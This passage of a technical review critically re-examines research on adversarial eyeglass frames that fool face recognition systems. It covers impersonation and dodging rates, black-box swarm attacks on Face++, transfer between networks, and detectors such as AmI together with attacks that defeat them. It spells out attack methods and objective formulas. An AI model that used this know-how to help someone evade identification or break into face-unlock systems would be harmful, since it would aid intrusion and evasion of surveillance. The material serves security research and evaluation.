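The impersonation rates have a different weakness, because Sharif and colleagues picked another random target whenever an attack failed. They tried 22 targets to get the twelve results they reported, and Bauer needed four before he successfully impersonated Aaron Eckhart. Attacks failed mainly because the patterns had extreme colours that did not print properly.

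The 68% average leaves out the ten abandoned targets. If all ten scored zero, the average over all 22 targets would be 37%. The abandoned targets probably did score close to zero, since the researchers kept even Bhagavatula's attempt to impersonate Daniel Radcliffe, which worked in only 3% of frames.

The 37% figure is the better guide for a wearer who needs the access rights of one particular person, because they can't discard difficult targets the way an intruder willing to pass as any employee of a company could.

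The retries also favor the AGN in the comparison with the 2016 attack. The 2016 attack appears to have had one attempt at each of the twelve final targets, which were chosen because the AGN had worked against them. A fair comparison would have tested both methods on the same 22 targets, or used separate replacement targets for each method. The AGN also had the advantage of 48 patterns to choose from for each attack.

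The article does not say whether the rerun of the 2016 attack used the green dots and projective alignment or the original small shifts and rotations. If it used the latter, some of the AGN's lead over the 2016 attack may come from better alignment rather than from the generator.

### From video frames to outcomes

How useful a per-frame success rate is depends on the setting. In the lecture slides *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Bauer gives the example of a wearer whom the recogniser gets wrong in 90% of video frames. That is complete success for someone logging on to a laptop, who needs to fool it only once, but complete failure at a political protest, where one correct frame is enough to identify the wearer. Bauer's "unhappy speculation" is that the glasses would probably not protect an individual from mass surveillance.

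The dodging results look less impressive by the standard of the protest. With the AGN eyeglasses, the network never ranked the wearer first in seven of the twelve videos, compared with three for the 2016 attack. In the other five AGN videos, it named the wearer at least once within a few seconds. A threshold would have rejected some of those correct answers, but Sharif and colleagues do not report how many. They point out that the wearer's mean probability was never above 0.40, "much below" the thresholds. But the 0.40 was for Sharif on the smaller OpenFace network, where the threshold was only 0.55, and the probability in some of his video frames may well have exceeded it.

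Impersonation looks more successful when judged by whether it could unlock a laptop. In eight of the twelve attacks, at least some video frames passed the threshold, so a system that allowed repeated attempts would eventually have let the wearer in.

### The same attack in 2016 and 2019

The 2016 attack did much worse in the later trial than in its first one.

| | Trial in 2016 | Rerun in the 2019 article |
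|---|---|---|
| Head movement | Slight | Up and down, left and right, in a circle |
| Pictures per attack | 30 to 50 photographs | About 75 video frames |
| Networks | Two based on Parkhi's | Two based on Parkhi's and two on OpenFace, all trained partly on faces with generated frames |
| Glasses under the paper | Ordinary glasses, with a larger pair for Sharif on the 10-person network | 3D-printed glasses, apparently of one shape |
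| Targets | Random | Random, with replacements when the AGN failed |
| Average dodging rate | 96% | 67% |
| Average impersonation rate | 68% | 31% |

In the rerun, the older method averaged 27% for impersonation on the two Parkhi networks and 34% on the OpenFace ones, so OpenFace does not explain the drop. Sharif explains only part of it, since the impersonation average without him still fell from 73% to 46%.

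Bauer impersonated Milla Jovovich on a ten-person Parkhi network in both trials, which allows a fairly direct comparison. The 2016 attack worked in 88% of pictures in the first trial and 63% in the second. The wider head movements and the new networks' training on faces with frames are both likely causes of the drop. The method had prepared the pattern only for small head movements. Nobody tested the two changes separately, so how much each contributed is unknown.

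The AGN's 68% in 2019 equals the 2016 attack's average in its first trial. The AGN was tested under harder conditions, with moving heads and better-prepared networks. On the other hand, the 2016 attack's first trial had no replacement targets.

### Under a lamp

For the trial under changing light, Sharif and colleagues placed a lamp with a 150-watt bulb about 45 degrees to the wearer's left and used a dimmer to vary the light from about 110 to 850 lux, roughly from a dim corridor to a brightly lit shop. Outdoor daylight is often more than ten times as bright as 850 lux. For each attack, they trained a new generator on 20 photographs taken across five evenly spaced light levels, then collected 40 video frames, eight per level. The impersonation targets were the final ones from the first trial.

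Excluding the baseline light level, dodging succeeded in an average of 96% of video frames and impersonation in 61%. Nine of the twelve dodging attacks succeeded in every frame, and the other three were all Sharif's.

As Sharif and colleagues note, these averages are comparable to those for moving heads. But in these trials the light varied, which makes the attack harder, and the heads stayed still, which makes it easier for most networks and angles. No trial combined head movement with changing light, although a person walking past a shop window would experience both.

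Success rates for individual impersonations changed far more than the average. Bhagavatula's success as S_D fell from 98% to 38%, while Bauer's as Brad Pitt rose from 65% to 100%. Six of the twelve rates went up, five went down and one stayed at 100%. Each attack used a newly trained generator and a new printed pattern, so some of this change is presumably due to variation between patterns. If so, the rate for a single pair of wearer and target in either trial is weak evidence of how well another print would work.

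To test whether the polynomials mattered, the researchers had Sharif try to dodge all four networks with frames from generators trained without them. His average success rate under changing light fell from 88% to 40%, with a p-value of 0.06. The drop is large and in the expected direction, but it rests on four attacks by the wearer who was hardest to disguise. It is also unclear whether the frames without polynomials still came from photographs at all five light levels. In the lecture slides, Bauer presents the result as a general rule that leaving light out of training reduces attack success by 50%, but a test with one wearer is too little evidence for that.

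### Pose, light and printability

Sharif and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects logistic regression to all the pictures from their physical trials to estimate how separate factors affected success. In this model, each factor multiplies the odds of success by a fixed amount. The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4. "Mixed-effects" means that the model also allows for groups of related pictures. It accounted for 70% of the variance.

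The effects of pose and light could differ between the two kinds of network. Combining the published coefficients gives these multipliers:

| Change | Parkhi networks | OpenFace networks |
|---|---|---|
| One degree further up or down | 0.94 | 1.12 |
| One degree further left or right | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| One degree more sideways tilt | 1.01 (not significant) | 0.54 |
| One light level brighter | 1.04 (not significant) | about 1.5 (not significant) |
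| Least printable colours instead of most printable | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 143 people instead of 10 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

On a Parkhi network, each degree the head turns to the side multiplies the odds of success by 0.94, so ten degrees multiplies them by about 0.54. The article gives 0.53 and describes the wearer as "0.53 times less likely" to succeed, but the factor applies to odds, not probability. If an impersonation works half the time from the front, its odds fall from 1 to 0.54 and its success rate falls to 35%. If a dodging attack works 97% of the time, its odds fall from about 32 to 17 and its success rate only falls to 95%. Bauer makes the same mistake more plainly in the slides by applying the 0.94 to the "attack success rate", which would mean that ten degrees cuts 97% to 52%.

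Looking up or down helped the wearer on OpenFace networks, where ten degrees multiplied the odds of success by about 3.1. In the 2017 preprint, Sharif and colleagues used a regression that did not separate the networks this way. They found that looking up or down helped overall, and advised operators to mount cameras at face level. The later results support that advice only for OpenFace, since a camera at face level would make the attack slightly easier on the Parkhi networks.

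Sideways tilt had the largest effect of any pose measure, on OpenFace, but the article's discussion doesn't mention it. Four degrees of tilt would cut the odds of dodging to less than a tenth of their original value, lowering a dodging rate of 97% to about 73%. This is surprising, because recognisers normally rotate a face upright before they analyse it. Tilt may have coincided with some other awkward position as the wearers moved their heads in a circle.

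The researchers conclude that the networks were equally likely to misclassify pictures at every light level, but the p-values of 0.12 and 0.14 mean only that they found no clear difference. Any such result also depends on the polynomials, given what happened to Sharif's frames without them.

The model's baseline, a ten-person Parkhi network with the head straight, the lowest light and the most printable colours, has odds of 1, or a success rate of 50%. Yet AGN frames succeeded 97% of the time on average against that network, even with moving heads. The model's listed factors also don't include whether the wearer was dodging or impersonating, although dodging worked far more often. The adjustments for groups of pictures, which the article does not report, may account for both discrepancies. The multipliers are therefore better suited to comparing conditions than to predicting how often a pair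 of glasses will work.

Frames with the highest non-printability scores (NPS) had about a third the odds of success of frames with the lowest, which fits what the researchers saw when they abandoned targets. Komkov and Petiushko did not need NPS for their hat sticker, but the results with the AGN frames suggest that colours outside the printer's range can still make adversarial glasses fail.

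## 2016 to 2021: many wearers and recognisers the attacker cannot inspect

In the trials with worn frames, the attacker had a copy of the recogniser and dozens of photographs of the wearer. Few people who want to get past a camera have both, so Sharif and colleagues also attacked a commercial service that they could only query, designed frames for people whose photographs they had not used, and tested frames on networks other than those used to design them. Other researchers then applied the attack to embedding models, which had become the usual design for face recognisers.

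### Searching for colours on Face++

In 2016, Sharif and colleagues attacked their ten-person recogniser on Face++ using only the three names and confidence scores it returned for each picture. The service allowed 50,000 free queries a month.

Without a gradient, they used particle swarm optimisation, a search method loosely modelled on a flock of birds. Each "bird", or particle, was one complete colouring of the frame. They started with 25 random colourings, all with smooth colour changes, pasted each onto the photograph and sent the 25 pictures to Face++. From each answer they computed a number to minimise:

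rank of the target × (top score / target's score)

If the target comes second with a score of 30 and the top name has 60, the number is 2 × 60/30 = 4. If the target's score rises to 40 and the top name's drops to 50, the number falls to 2.5. Its minimum is 1, when the target comes first. A colouring that leaves the target out of the top three gets 50.

Each colouring then moves partway towards its own best version so far and partway towards the best version any of the 25 has found, with some randomness in both steps. Suppose a pixel value is 0.2, and it was 0.4 in the colouring's own best version and 0.8 in the swarm's best. With weights of 0.3 and 0.6, the value rises by 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.42, to 0.62. Sharif and colleagues gave the swarm's best more weight than each colouring's own best.

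While every colouring scores 50, the scores give the search no direction. The program therefore first tried to impersonate someone who did appear among the three names, which might bring the real target onto the list. If a new name appeared, that person could become the next intermediate target.

Sharif and colleagues tried four pairs, three times each. They chose two pairs at random and the other two because the target was not among the top three matches for the original photograph.

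| Person in the photograph | Target | Average number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Clive Owen | Bauer | 109 |
| Drew Barrymore | Bhagavatula | 134 |
| A female colleague | Sharif | 25 |
| The same colleague | Clive Owen | 59 |

All twelve runs succeeded, with no acceptance threshold. Even 134 queries is less than 0.3% of the free monthly allowance, and Sharif and colleagues concluded that limiting queries will not always stop an attack.

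The third pair took 25 queries and the swarm had 25 members, so the search apparently ended in its first round, when one of the random colourings succeeded before any had been adjusted. Sharif, the only person wearing glasses in the training photographs, was probably the easiest target on the list for anyone in glasses. The other three pairs took roughly two to five rounds, so the search probably did help with those.

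The test was easy because there were only ten people to choose from and each answer listed three of them. With a gallery of thousands, most targets would not be on the list at the start of the search. Nobody wore the frames, and each run fitted a pattern to one photograph without the penalties and random placement that the printed frames had needed. The search also depends on confidence scores, which an attacker would not get from a door that only opens or stays shut.

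### A few designs for many people

Sharif and colleagues returned to the problem of making frames for many wearers in their 2019 article. With universal frames, people could choose from a small collection without a separate computation for each wearer and without giving anyone their photographs.

The first attempt was to train one AGN, the network that draws frames, on photographs of many people at once. With a large number of people, it began to draw conspicuous patterns that no longer looked like glasses. Sharif and colleagues suspected that similar faces would be easier to disguise with the same frame, so they divided the people into groups:

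1. They turned each photograph into a vector with the recogniser's own feature layers, which produce 128 numbers in OpenFace and far more in Parkhi's network.
2. They sorted the vectors into clusters of ten people with k-means++, a standard method for grouping nearby points.
3. They trained a separate generator for each cluster.
4. They drew 100 designs from the resulting set of generators and looked for the best one, two, five or ten.

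The best ten designs are those that together work for the most people. The ten with the highest individual success rates may all work for the same people. Suppose one design works for Ann, Ben and Carla, a second for Ann and Ben, and a third only for David. The first and third together cover four people, while the first and second cover three. There are about 17 trillion ways to pick ten designs out of 100, so the researchers used an approximate method that guarantees at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

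They tested this on the two 143-person networks. To make dodging harder, they used the two photographs of each person that the networks recognised most confidently, one for training and the other for testing. They repeated each experiment five times with different random training groups.

Ten designs from a generator trained on 100 people let 92% of the remaining people dodge the Parkhi network and 94% dodge OpenFace. With only five people in training, five designs let more than half dodge recognition. These tests were digital, and Sharif and colleagues explain that a physical trial would have needed more people than they could manage.

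The 92% and 94% success rates are probably too high for a new group of people. Only 43 people were outside the training group, and the researchers picked the ten best designs using the test photographs. Some of those designs must have been chosen because they happened to suit those 43 faces. It would have been fairer to choose the designs using one group and count successes on another.

A person also counts as a success if any of the ten designs works, though finding out which one requires access to the recogniser or a similar one. Having ten tries would raise the success rate even with ordinary frames. An ordinary generated frame misleads the larger OpenFace network 22% of the time, so if ten such frames had independent effects, 92% of people would find one that worked. The effects are certainly not independent, since a face that resists one ordinary frame probably resists others. Sharif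 and colleagues included ordinary frames as a baseline and found that success depended mainly on the number of people used in training, so the computed patterns did matter.

### Frames made for one network and tried on another

Sharif and colleagues tested whether dodging transferred from one network to another, although they had not designed their frames for this. They tested the AGN frames that dodged a Parkhi network on the OpenFace network with the same list of people, then did the reverse. For worn frames, they took the video images that had fooled the first network and ran them through the second.

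| Made for | Tested on | Image files | Worn frames | Ordinary frames, in image files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkhi, 10 people | OpenFace, 10 people | 63% | 44% | 14% |
| OpenFace, 10 people | Parkhi, 10 people | 10% | 28% | 3% |
| Parkhi, 143 people | OpenFace, 143 people | 88% | 52% | 22% |
| OpenFace, 143 people | Parkhi, 143 people | 12% | 20% | 5% |

The last column gives the rate at which harmless generated frames misled the network in the second column. The worn-frame rates have no acceptance threshold. For image files, the article does not specify whether the wearer's probability on the second network also had to fall below 0.01, as it did on the first.

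Dodging transferred far better from Parkhi's network to OpenFace than in the other direction. Universal frames followed the same pattern, with 82% transferring to OpenFace and 26% to Parkhi's network. This is partly because OpenFace, a much smaller and less accurate network, is easier to mislead. The gap is smaller when adversarial frames are compared with ordinary ones. They misled OpenFace about four times as often as ordinary frames did, and Parkhi's network two to three times as often.

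The low rates also rest on few cases. The 10% is three successes in 30 attempts, and harmless frames would have produced about one.

Transfer to Parkhi's network was better with worn frames than in image files, which is odd because printing and photographing normally weaken an attack. The printed patterns may have been stronger, because they were trained to fool the recogniser across many photographs of the wearer. Or the three wearers may have been easier to misidentify than the average person on the list. Nobody tested whether impersonation transfers. That would be harder to achieve, because the second network has to make the same specific mistake as the first.

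### ArcFace and a matter of hundredths

With an embedding model, the attacker has no list of probabilities to work on, only a comparison of two face vectors, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The value is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance that FaceNet uses equals 2 − 2cos(a, b), so both measures give the same ranking of matches.

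In *On adversarial patches*, Pautov, Melnikov and colleagues (2019) attacked a public 100-layer ArcFace model to which they had white-box access. The wearer first put on glasses with a printed chessboard pattern, and the researchers marked its corners in each photograph to work out how a flat pattern would appear on the glasses. One projective transformation per photograph was enough for glasses, as it had been with the green dots that Sharif and colleagues used.

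The researchers made the pattern greyscale because printers and cameras both alter colours. The frames were large, 16.5 by 6.4 centimetres, and the researchers found that the size of the rims and bridge was crucial.

Their objective has two terms, similarity and the smoothness penalty TV. But the printed formulas for the first term have the wrong signs. For dodging, they minimise −cos(altered face, wearer), which would make the wearer easier to recognise. For impersonation, they minimise cos(altered face, target), which would move the wearer away from the target. The correct versions are:

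- **Dodging:** minimise the average of cos(altered face, wearer) + 0.001 · TV
- **Impersonation:** minimise the average of −cos(altered face, target) + 0.001 · TV

The stated stopping rule doesn't work with the corrected signs either. It ends the search once the similarity term falls below zero. For impersonation, that would happen as soon as the similarity to the target was positive. The published similarities are much higher than zero, so the program presumably differed from the description.

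For the impersonation trial with glasses, Pautov and colleagues report these averages:

| Photographs | Similarity to the wearer | Similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.65 to 0.70 | Below 0.30 |
| 14 training photographs, frame pasted in | 0.041 | 0.648 |
| 3 other photographs, frame pasted in | 0.317 | 0.451 |
| 5 photographs of the worn frame | 0.305 | 0.363 |

The similarity to the target fell by 0.285 between the first set of pasted frames and the worn pair. About 70% of that drop had already appeared in the three other photographs, before anyone printed the frames. Fourteen photographs were probably too few, and the pattern had overfitted to them.

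If the system picks the closest match, the worn frame succeeded on average, because 0.363 is more than 0.305. But the difference is only 0.058 and each average has a standard error of 0.024, so five photographs leave some doubt even about which person the system would pick.

An acceptance threshold is a harder test. If the threshold is below 0.305, the average photograph passes as both the target and the wearer. Between 0.305 and 0.363, it passes only as the target. Above 0.363, it passes as neither, so the frames work for dodging but not for impersonation.

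Pautov and colleagues give no threshold, but a later study allows a rough estimate. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, tested another version of ArcFace with MTCNN, the face detector Pautov and colleagues also used. They set the threshold to accept 5% of non-matching faces. In one test, altered pictures had an average similarity of 0.32 to other photographs of the same person, and 53% of them escaped recognition, so their threshold was probably close to 0.32.

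At that threshold, the frames would barely succeed as an impersonation. But a system that accepts one stranger in twenty is not very secure, and a slightly stricter threshold would exceed 0.363 and reject the impersonation. It could still accept all the wearer's undisguised photographs in this trial, which scored at least 0.65. The result is fairly good evidence that the frames work for dodging, but weak evidence that they work for impersonation.

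### Why a pattern fits one network too well

Pautov and colleagues noticed that sketches of facial features had appeared on their patches, roughly where the features would be. Xiao and colleagues turned a similar idea into a method. Their attacker cannot query the recogniser, so the pattern has to transfer from a substitute network that the attacker has.

They first computed ordinary patches pixel by pixel on the substitute, using common techniques to help the patches transfer to other networks, such as randomly altering the picture in each round and blurring the gradient. The patches fooled the substitute in essentially every case but did much worse on other networks. Two observations suggested overfitting, meaning that the patches relied on peculiarities of the substitute.

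The first concerned the starting point of the search. When the search for an ArcFace impersonation began with the target's face in the frame area instead of the wearer's, success on a second network, CosFace, rose from 37% to 50%. Success on ArcFace was 100% both times. Many different patterns work equally well against the substitute network, and the search settles on one near its starting point, whether or not that pattern also works against other networks.

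Second, allowing larger changes to each pixel at first improved transfer and then reduced it, with the best results at a limit of about 40 on the scale from 0 to 255. A higher limit can't make the best available pattern worse, but it gives the search more ways to exploit the substitute.

### Searching among faces

Xiao and colleagues' remedy, the generative adversarial patch or GenAP, restricts the search to patterns that look like parts of human faces. They took StyleGAN2, a generator already trained to draw realistic faces from a list of numbers, and left its weights alone. The attack changes only the list, called the latent vector:

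1. Start with a random latent vector s and let the generator draw a face, h(s).
2. Cut the area of the frame out of that face and paste it onto the wearer's photograph.
3. Alter the combined picture slightly at random, in one version of the method.
4. Measure its distance from the target's photograph with the substitute network.
5. Pass the gradient back through the generator to s, adjust s, and repeat, 100 times in all.

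In symbols, with M equal to 1 inside the frame and 0 elsewhere, the picture is

x = (1 − M) · wearer's photograph + M · h(s)

and the search for an impersonation minimises |g(x) − g(target)|², where g is the substitute network. For dodging, it maximises the distance from another photograph of the wearer.

In an AGN, by contrast, the attack changes the generator's weights, and the generator draws glasses. GenAP's frames contain bits of eyebrow, eyelid and skin. All face recognisers have to respond to such features, which is presumably why the patterns transfer. Xiao and colleagues did not test whether anyone could wear the frames without attracting attention.

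They compared the methods on 400 pairs of photographs for each goal. These results are for patterns computed on ArcFace, with high-quality celebrity photographs, in image files:

| Goal and method | CosFace | FaceNet | Face++ | Aliyun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging, ordinary patch | 30% | 71% | 16% | 74% |
| Dodging, GenAP | 61% | 94% | 80% | 99% |
| Impersonation, target's face pasted into the frame area | 37% | 30% | 24% | 9% |
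| Impersonation, ordinary patch | 37% | 27% | 19% | 7% |
| Impersonation, ordinary patch started from the target's face | 50% | 34% | 25% | 8% |
| Impersonation, GenAP | 58% | 46% | 34% | 17% |

Aliyun is Alibaba's cloud service. The figures for it and Face++ describe the services as they were around 2021.

The third row is a control, since cutting a frame-shaped piece out of the target's photograph takes no optimisation. The cutout did at least as well as the ordinary patch on all four systems. GenAP beat both, so its success does not come merely from copying the target.

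The dodging comparison may overstate GenAP's advantage. The main text gives a limit of 40 for the ordinary patches, but the appendix gives 255 for dodging, which is no limit. If the appendix is right, the ordinary patches were tested at a setting that had transferred worse in the impersonation tests. GenAP's advantage also depended on the substitute model. With FaceNet as the substitute, ordinary patches started from the target's face were better than GenAP at impersonating people on ArcFace and CosFace.

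Further tests support the explanation that face-like features matter. Xiao and colleagues replaced the face generator with the same network trained on pictures of cars. Its patterns still fooled ArcFace 99% of the time, but the impersonation rate fell from 58% to 10% on CosFace and from 46% to 11% on FaceNet, so narrowing the search was evidently not enough by itself. With random weights, the generator fooled even ArcFace only 26% of the time.

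For the three local networks, Xiao and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest accuracy on 6,000 image pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, half of them showing the same person. This gives equal weight to accepting a stranger and rejecting a genuine customer. The operator of a payment system would want a much stricter threshold, which fewer impersonations would pass.

Impersonation was also harder when the system searched a gallery of 400 people for the closest match, without a threshold. GenAP's success rate fell from 58% to 34% on CosFace and from 46% to 28% on FaceNet. Dodging became easier, because any of the other 399 people could be the closest match.

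### The printed GenAP frames

One volunteer wore printed frames designed to impersonate three celebrities, a man and two women. Xiao and colleagues filmed him from the front and took 100 random video frames for each design. They had computed the patterns on ArcFace and tested them on the other two networks. The average similarities to the target, which the paper apparently prints multiplied by 100, were:

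| Recogniser | Method | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosFace | Ordinary patch | 0.168 | 0.182 | 0.041 |
| CosFace | GenAP | 0.272 | 0.214 | 0.120 |
| FaceNet | Ordinary patch | 0.233 | −0.039 | 0.322 |
| FaceNet | GenAP | 0.228 | 0.246 | 0.334 |

The ordinary patches here are the better kind, which start from the target's face. GenAP raised the similarity for all three targets on CosFace, but on FaceNet it made a large difference for one target and almost none for the other two.

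Xiao and colleagues conclude that the patterns keep their high transferability after printing. The table shows that GenAP usually transferred better than the ordinary patch, but not that a system would have accepted the wearer. The paper gives neither success rates for the worn frames nor the two networks' numerical thresholds, and acceptance depends heavily on the thresholds. With a threshold of 0.20, GenAP's average would pass for two targets on CosFace and all three on FaceNet. At 0.25, it would pass for one target on each network, and at 0.35 for none. The two networks may also have different thresholds, so 0.272 on CosFace could be a better result than 0.334 on FaceNet.

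The similarities without frames are also missing, so some of the 0.334 may be ordinary resemblance. Two strangers can have a similarity well above zero. In the trial by Pautov and colleagues, the starting values ranged up to 0.30.

### Unknown steps around the network

Even an attacker who has an exact copy of the network may not know which face detector the system uses to crop its pictures, or how it resizes them. Croft and colleagues tested how much this matters, using seven detectors, four resizing methods and 3,000 photographs of 300 celebrities.

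Their attacks were digital, with nothing printed or worn. They spread faint noise over the picture to prevent recognition. Each attack ran against the same ArcFace network it had been computed on, so only the preparation of the picture differed.

When the attack and the recognition system used the same face detector, at least 99% of the altered pictures escaped recognition. Noise computed for the crops of two detectors, MediaPipe and Centerface, worked 100% of the time with those crops but only 22% of the time when the system cropped with OpenCV's detector. Noise made for MTCNN still worked at least 98% of the time with RetinaFace, which crops faces in much the same way. The method of resizing had little effect on transfer.

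The acceptance threshold also seems to depend on the detector. Altered pictures escaped recognition 80% of the time with Dlib's crops, where their average similarity to the person's other photographs was 0.41, but only 22% of the time with OpenCV's crops, where the average was lower, at 0.36. Croft and colleagues set each threshold to accept 5% of non-matching faces, so the same network must have needed a noticeably higher threshold with Dlib. A similarity like the 0.363 from the ArcFace glasses could therefore be accepted as a match in one system and rejected in another that runs the same network.

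Adversarial noise can also move the crop. When Croft and colleagues detected the face again with MTCNN after the attack, the box shifted slightly. For one attack, this raised the similarity to the original photograph from −0.58 to −0.30. An unaltered copy would score 1, so the noise lost about 18% of its effect.

It is unclear how far this applies to glasses. A printed frame has strong colours in one place, and its designers already move it around at random during the computation, so it may be less sensitive to the crop than faint noise is. But the frame sits right beside the eyes, which many systems use to align the face. An attacker could prepare for several detectors at once. When Croft and colleagues did this with noise originally made for MTCNN's crops, the success rate with OpenCV's crops rose from 66% to 90%.

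Many complete products also check whether the face in front of the camera is real. The 2025 conference paper *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models* describes attacks on recognisers as less practical against such systems, because the check catches a substantial number of them. The trials of the GenAP frames and the ArcFace glasses did not include such a check.

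Trying the frames on a phone would test the whole attack at once, but it would need a control. The British consumer organisation Which? reported in *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data* that it had tested 208 phones since October 2022 and unlocked 133 of them with a printed photograph of the owner. If a phone opens for a flat photograph, opening it with printed glasses is little evidence that the pattern on them works.

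## 2018 to 2026: recognisers trained to withstand the frames

An operator can respond to adversarial frames by training the recogniser to identify the wearer correctly despite them, or by adding a check that rejects suspicious pictures. Sharif and colleagues tried both for their 2019 article.

The researchers first trained the networks on photographs with ordinary frames added, which cut the rate at which such frames misled the two Parkhi networks from 7.81% and 26.87% to 4.60% or less. Each training batch was half original photographs and half copies with frames, and using more than two copies per photograph brought no further improvement. The OpenFace networks were harder to fix. Even with an extra layer and 10 or 100 copies of each photograph, ordinary frames still misled them in 14% and 22% of cases.

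The training did not stop computed patterns. All the AGN success rates in the article come from networks that had trained on frames, and every dodging attempt in image files succeeded. Sharif and colleagues report no AGN attacks on networks without this training, so it may have made the attack a little harder. Ordinary designs teach the network that glasses don't identify a person, but they prepare it poorly for computed designs because hardly any of them shift its output in the direction an attacker would calculate.

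### A detector the attacker could inspect

Sharif and colleagues checked for attacks with a detector designed by Metzen and colleagues, a small network that takes in the recogniser's intermediate values and classifies the picture as an attack or not. It was among the most effective detectors of faint adversarial changes. They attached it to the Parkhi network and trained it on 20 photographs of each of 170 people, along with an adversarial version of each photograph. When tested on 20 other people, it flagged every attack and nothing else (100% recall and 100% precision).

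They then trained AGNs to fool the recogniser and the detector together, with white-box access to both. They added a term to the generator's objective to reward errors by the detector. An attempt counted as a success only if it met the usual criteria for the recogniser and the detector gave "not adversarial" a probability above 0.5.

Every dodging attempt still succeeded. Impersonation succeeded in every attempt on the ten-person network and in 90% of attempts on the 143-person network, compared with 88% without a detector. The detector had scored perfectly only against attacks that were not designed to fool it.

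Participants in the user study marked 49% of AGN frames as real, and 43% when the frames also had to fool the detector. That drop is modest, since the 2016 designs for image files scored 31% without having to fool any detector. Sharif and colleagues tested attacks on the detector only in image files. They also do not describe retraining the detector on the frames that had beaten it, which an operator would presumably try next.

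### Checking the name against facial features

Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, built a detector called AmI around a different idea. If a network names someone because of their eyes, nose and mouth, the name should survive when those features count for more. If the name depends on something no person would notice, it should change. AmI works as follows:

1. Replace one feature in a photograph, such as the nose, with other people's noses. Note the neurons (the network's internal values) that change more than the median for their layer.
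2. Copy the original nose into other people's photographs. Note the neurons that change no more than the median.
3. Keep the neurons on both lists, which Tao and colleagues call witnesses. They used ten photographs and a majority vote, and found fewer than 20 witnesses per feature in any layer.
4. Make a second version of the recogniser that strengthens the witnesses and weakens the other neurons, without any new training.
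5. Run both versions on each new picture and reject it if they give different names.

Tao and colleagues tested AmI on eyeglass frames. They had no code for the 2016 attack, so they wrote their own from the published description and used it to create impersonation attacks in image files. AmI detected 85% of the attack images and wrongly flagged 9.91% of ordinary photographs. Feature squeezing, an older check that reduces the number of colours and smooths the image, detected 73% or 58% of the attack images, depending on the target, and wrongly flagged 23.32% of ordinary photographs.

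Of the seven kinds of attack in the test, frames were the hardest for AmI to detect. It detected at least 90% of each of the others. Leaving out the witnesses for one eye lowered detection of frames to between 73% and 80%. This counts against the explanation that frames get through because they sit beside the eyes and act on the eye neurons, since leaving out those witnesses should then have improved detection.

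None of these attacks took AmI into account. Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, concluded that AmI is not robust. Carlini's attack also ignored the detector when computing changes to the picture. It picked a wrong name at random, computed a faint change to the whole picture that made the original recogniser choose that name with high confidence, and checked whether AmI's second version chose the same name. If not, it tried another name. It always succeeded eventually, after a median of 25 attempts.

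The two results are more compatible than they seem. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts corresponds to a chance of about 2.7%, so AmI still caught about 97% of individual pictures. Tao and colleagues had reported 97% to 100% for a similar attack, in a test that gave the attacker one attempt per picture.

Carlini did not use frames, but retrying should be easier with them, because AmI already failed to detect 15% of frames. If each new frame had a 15% chance of escaping detection, an attacker would probably find one that did within five attempts. The attacker would need a copy of the detector or another way to learn whether it had flagged a frame.

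Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, reran AmI with its published code and could not reproduce the 85%. At the default setting, it detected only 36% of frames when the target was the first name on the list and 44% when it was the name after the wearer's. The cause was a constant, β, in the formula that strengthens a witness neuron with value v:

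v′ = 1.15v + (1 − e^(−(v − min)/(βσ))) · v

Here min and σ are the smallest value and the standard deviation among the witnesses in the same layer. A smaller β strengthens the witnesses more. For a neuron three standard deviations above the minimum, the default β of 60 multiplies the value by 1.20, while a β of 5 multiplies it by 1.60.

Ma and Ye got back to 85% by setting β to 19 for one set of frames and 16.5 for the other. Other attacks needed values from 8 to 14. An operator can't choose β this way, because nobody knows in advance which attack is coming. The rerun also casts doubt on the false-alarm rates. Tao and colleagues report rates of 9.91% on one collection of photographs and 8.97% on another, but give only one value of β, 60. If their detection rates needed several values of β, it is unclear which detection rates go with those false-alarm rates.

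With β at 5, AmI also caught the three pictures from a rerun of Carlini's attack that had escaped it at the default setting. But it flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 altered pictures in Ma and Ye's test that the recogniser had still named correctly, or 92%. A door system that rejected its users this often would turn nearly all of them away, though 92% is not quite a false-alarm rate because these weren't ordinary photographs.

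### Why training on faint changes fails

Even a perfect detector has limited value against dodging. Rejecting an image is enough to keep a door shut, but it doesn't identify a person filmed by a street camera. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, therefore sought a recogniser that would identify the wearer correctly despite the frames.

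They used ten celebrities with 300 to 500 photographs each, far more than the 40 or so per person in the Carnegie Mellon studies. They kept the convolutional layers of Parkhi's network and trained new final layers. The resulting network correctly identified 98.94% of 470 test photographs. They then ran the 2016 attack for up to 300 steps, with the same frame shape covering 6.5% of the picture. The goal was dodging, and the attacker had white-box access to each defended network. They ran the attack digitally, on image files, with no penalties for roughness or unprintable colours.

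Wu and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of attacked pictures that the network still identified correctly, with no acceptance threshold. High accuracy against dodging also rules out most impersonation, because a picture identified correctly has not been mistaken for the target.

They began with adversarial training in the form developed by Madry and colleagues. It looks for the weights θ that minimise

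the average over photographs x of [ the maximum of loss(f_θ(x + δ), correct name) over every change δ with |δ| ≤ ε ]

The part in brackets represents an attacker looking for the most damaging change δ that moves no colour value by more than ε. The part outside represents training, which adjusts the weights so that even this change does little harm. Finding the true maximum is too hard, so the study approximates it with 7 or 50 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD).

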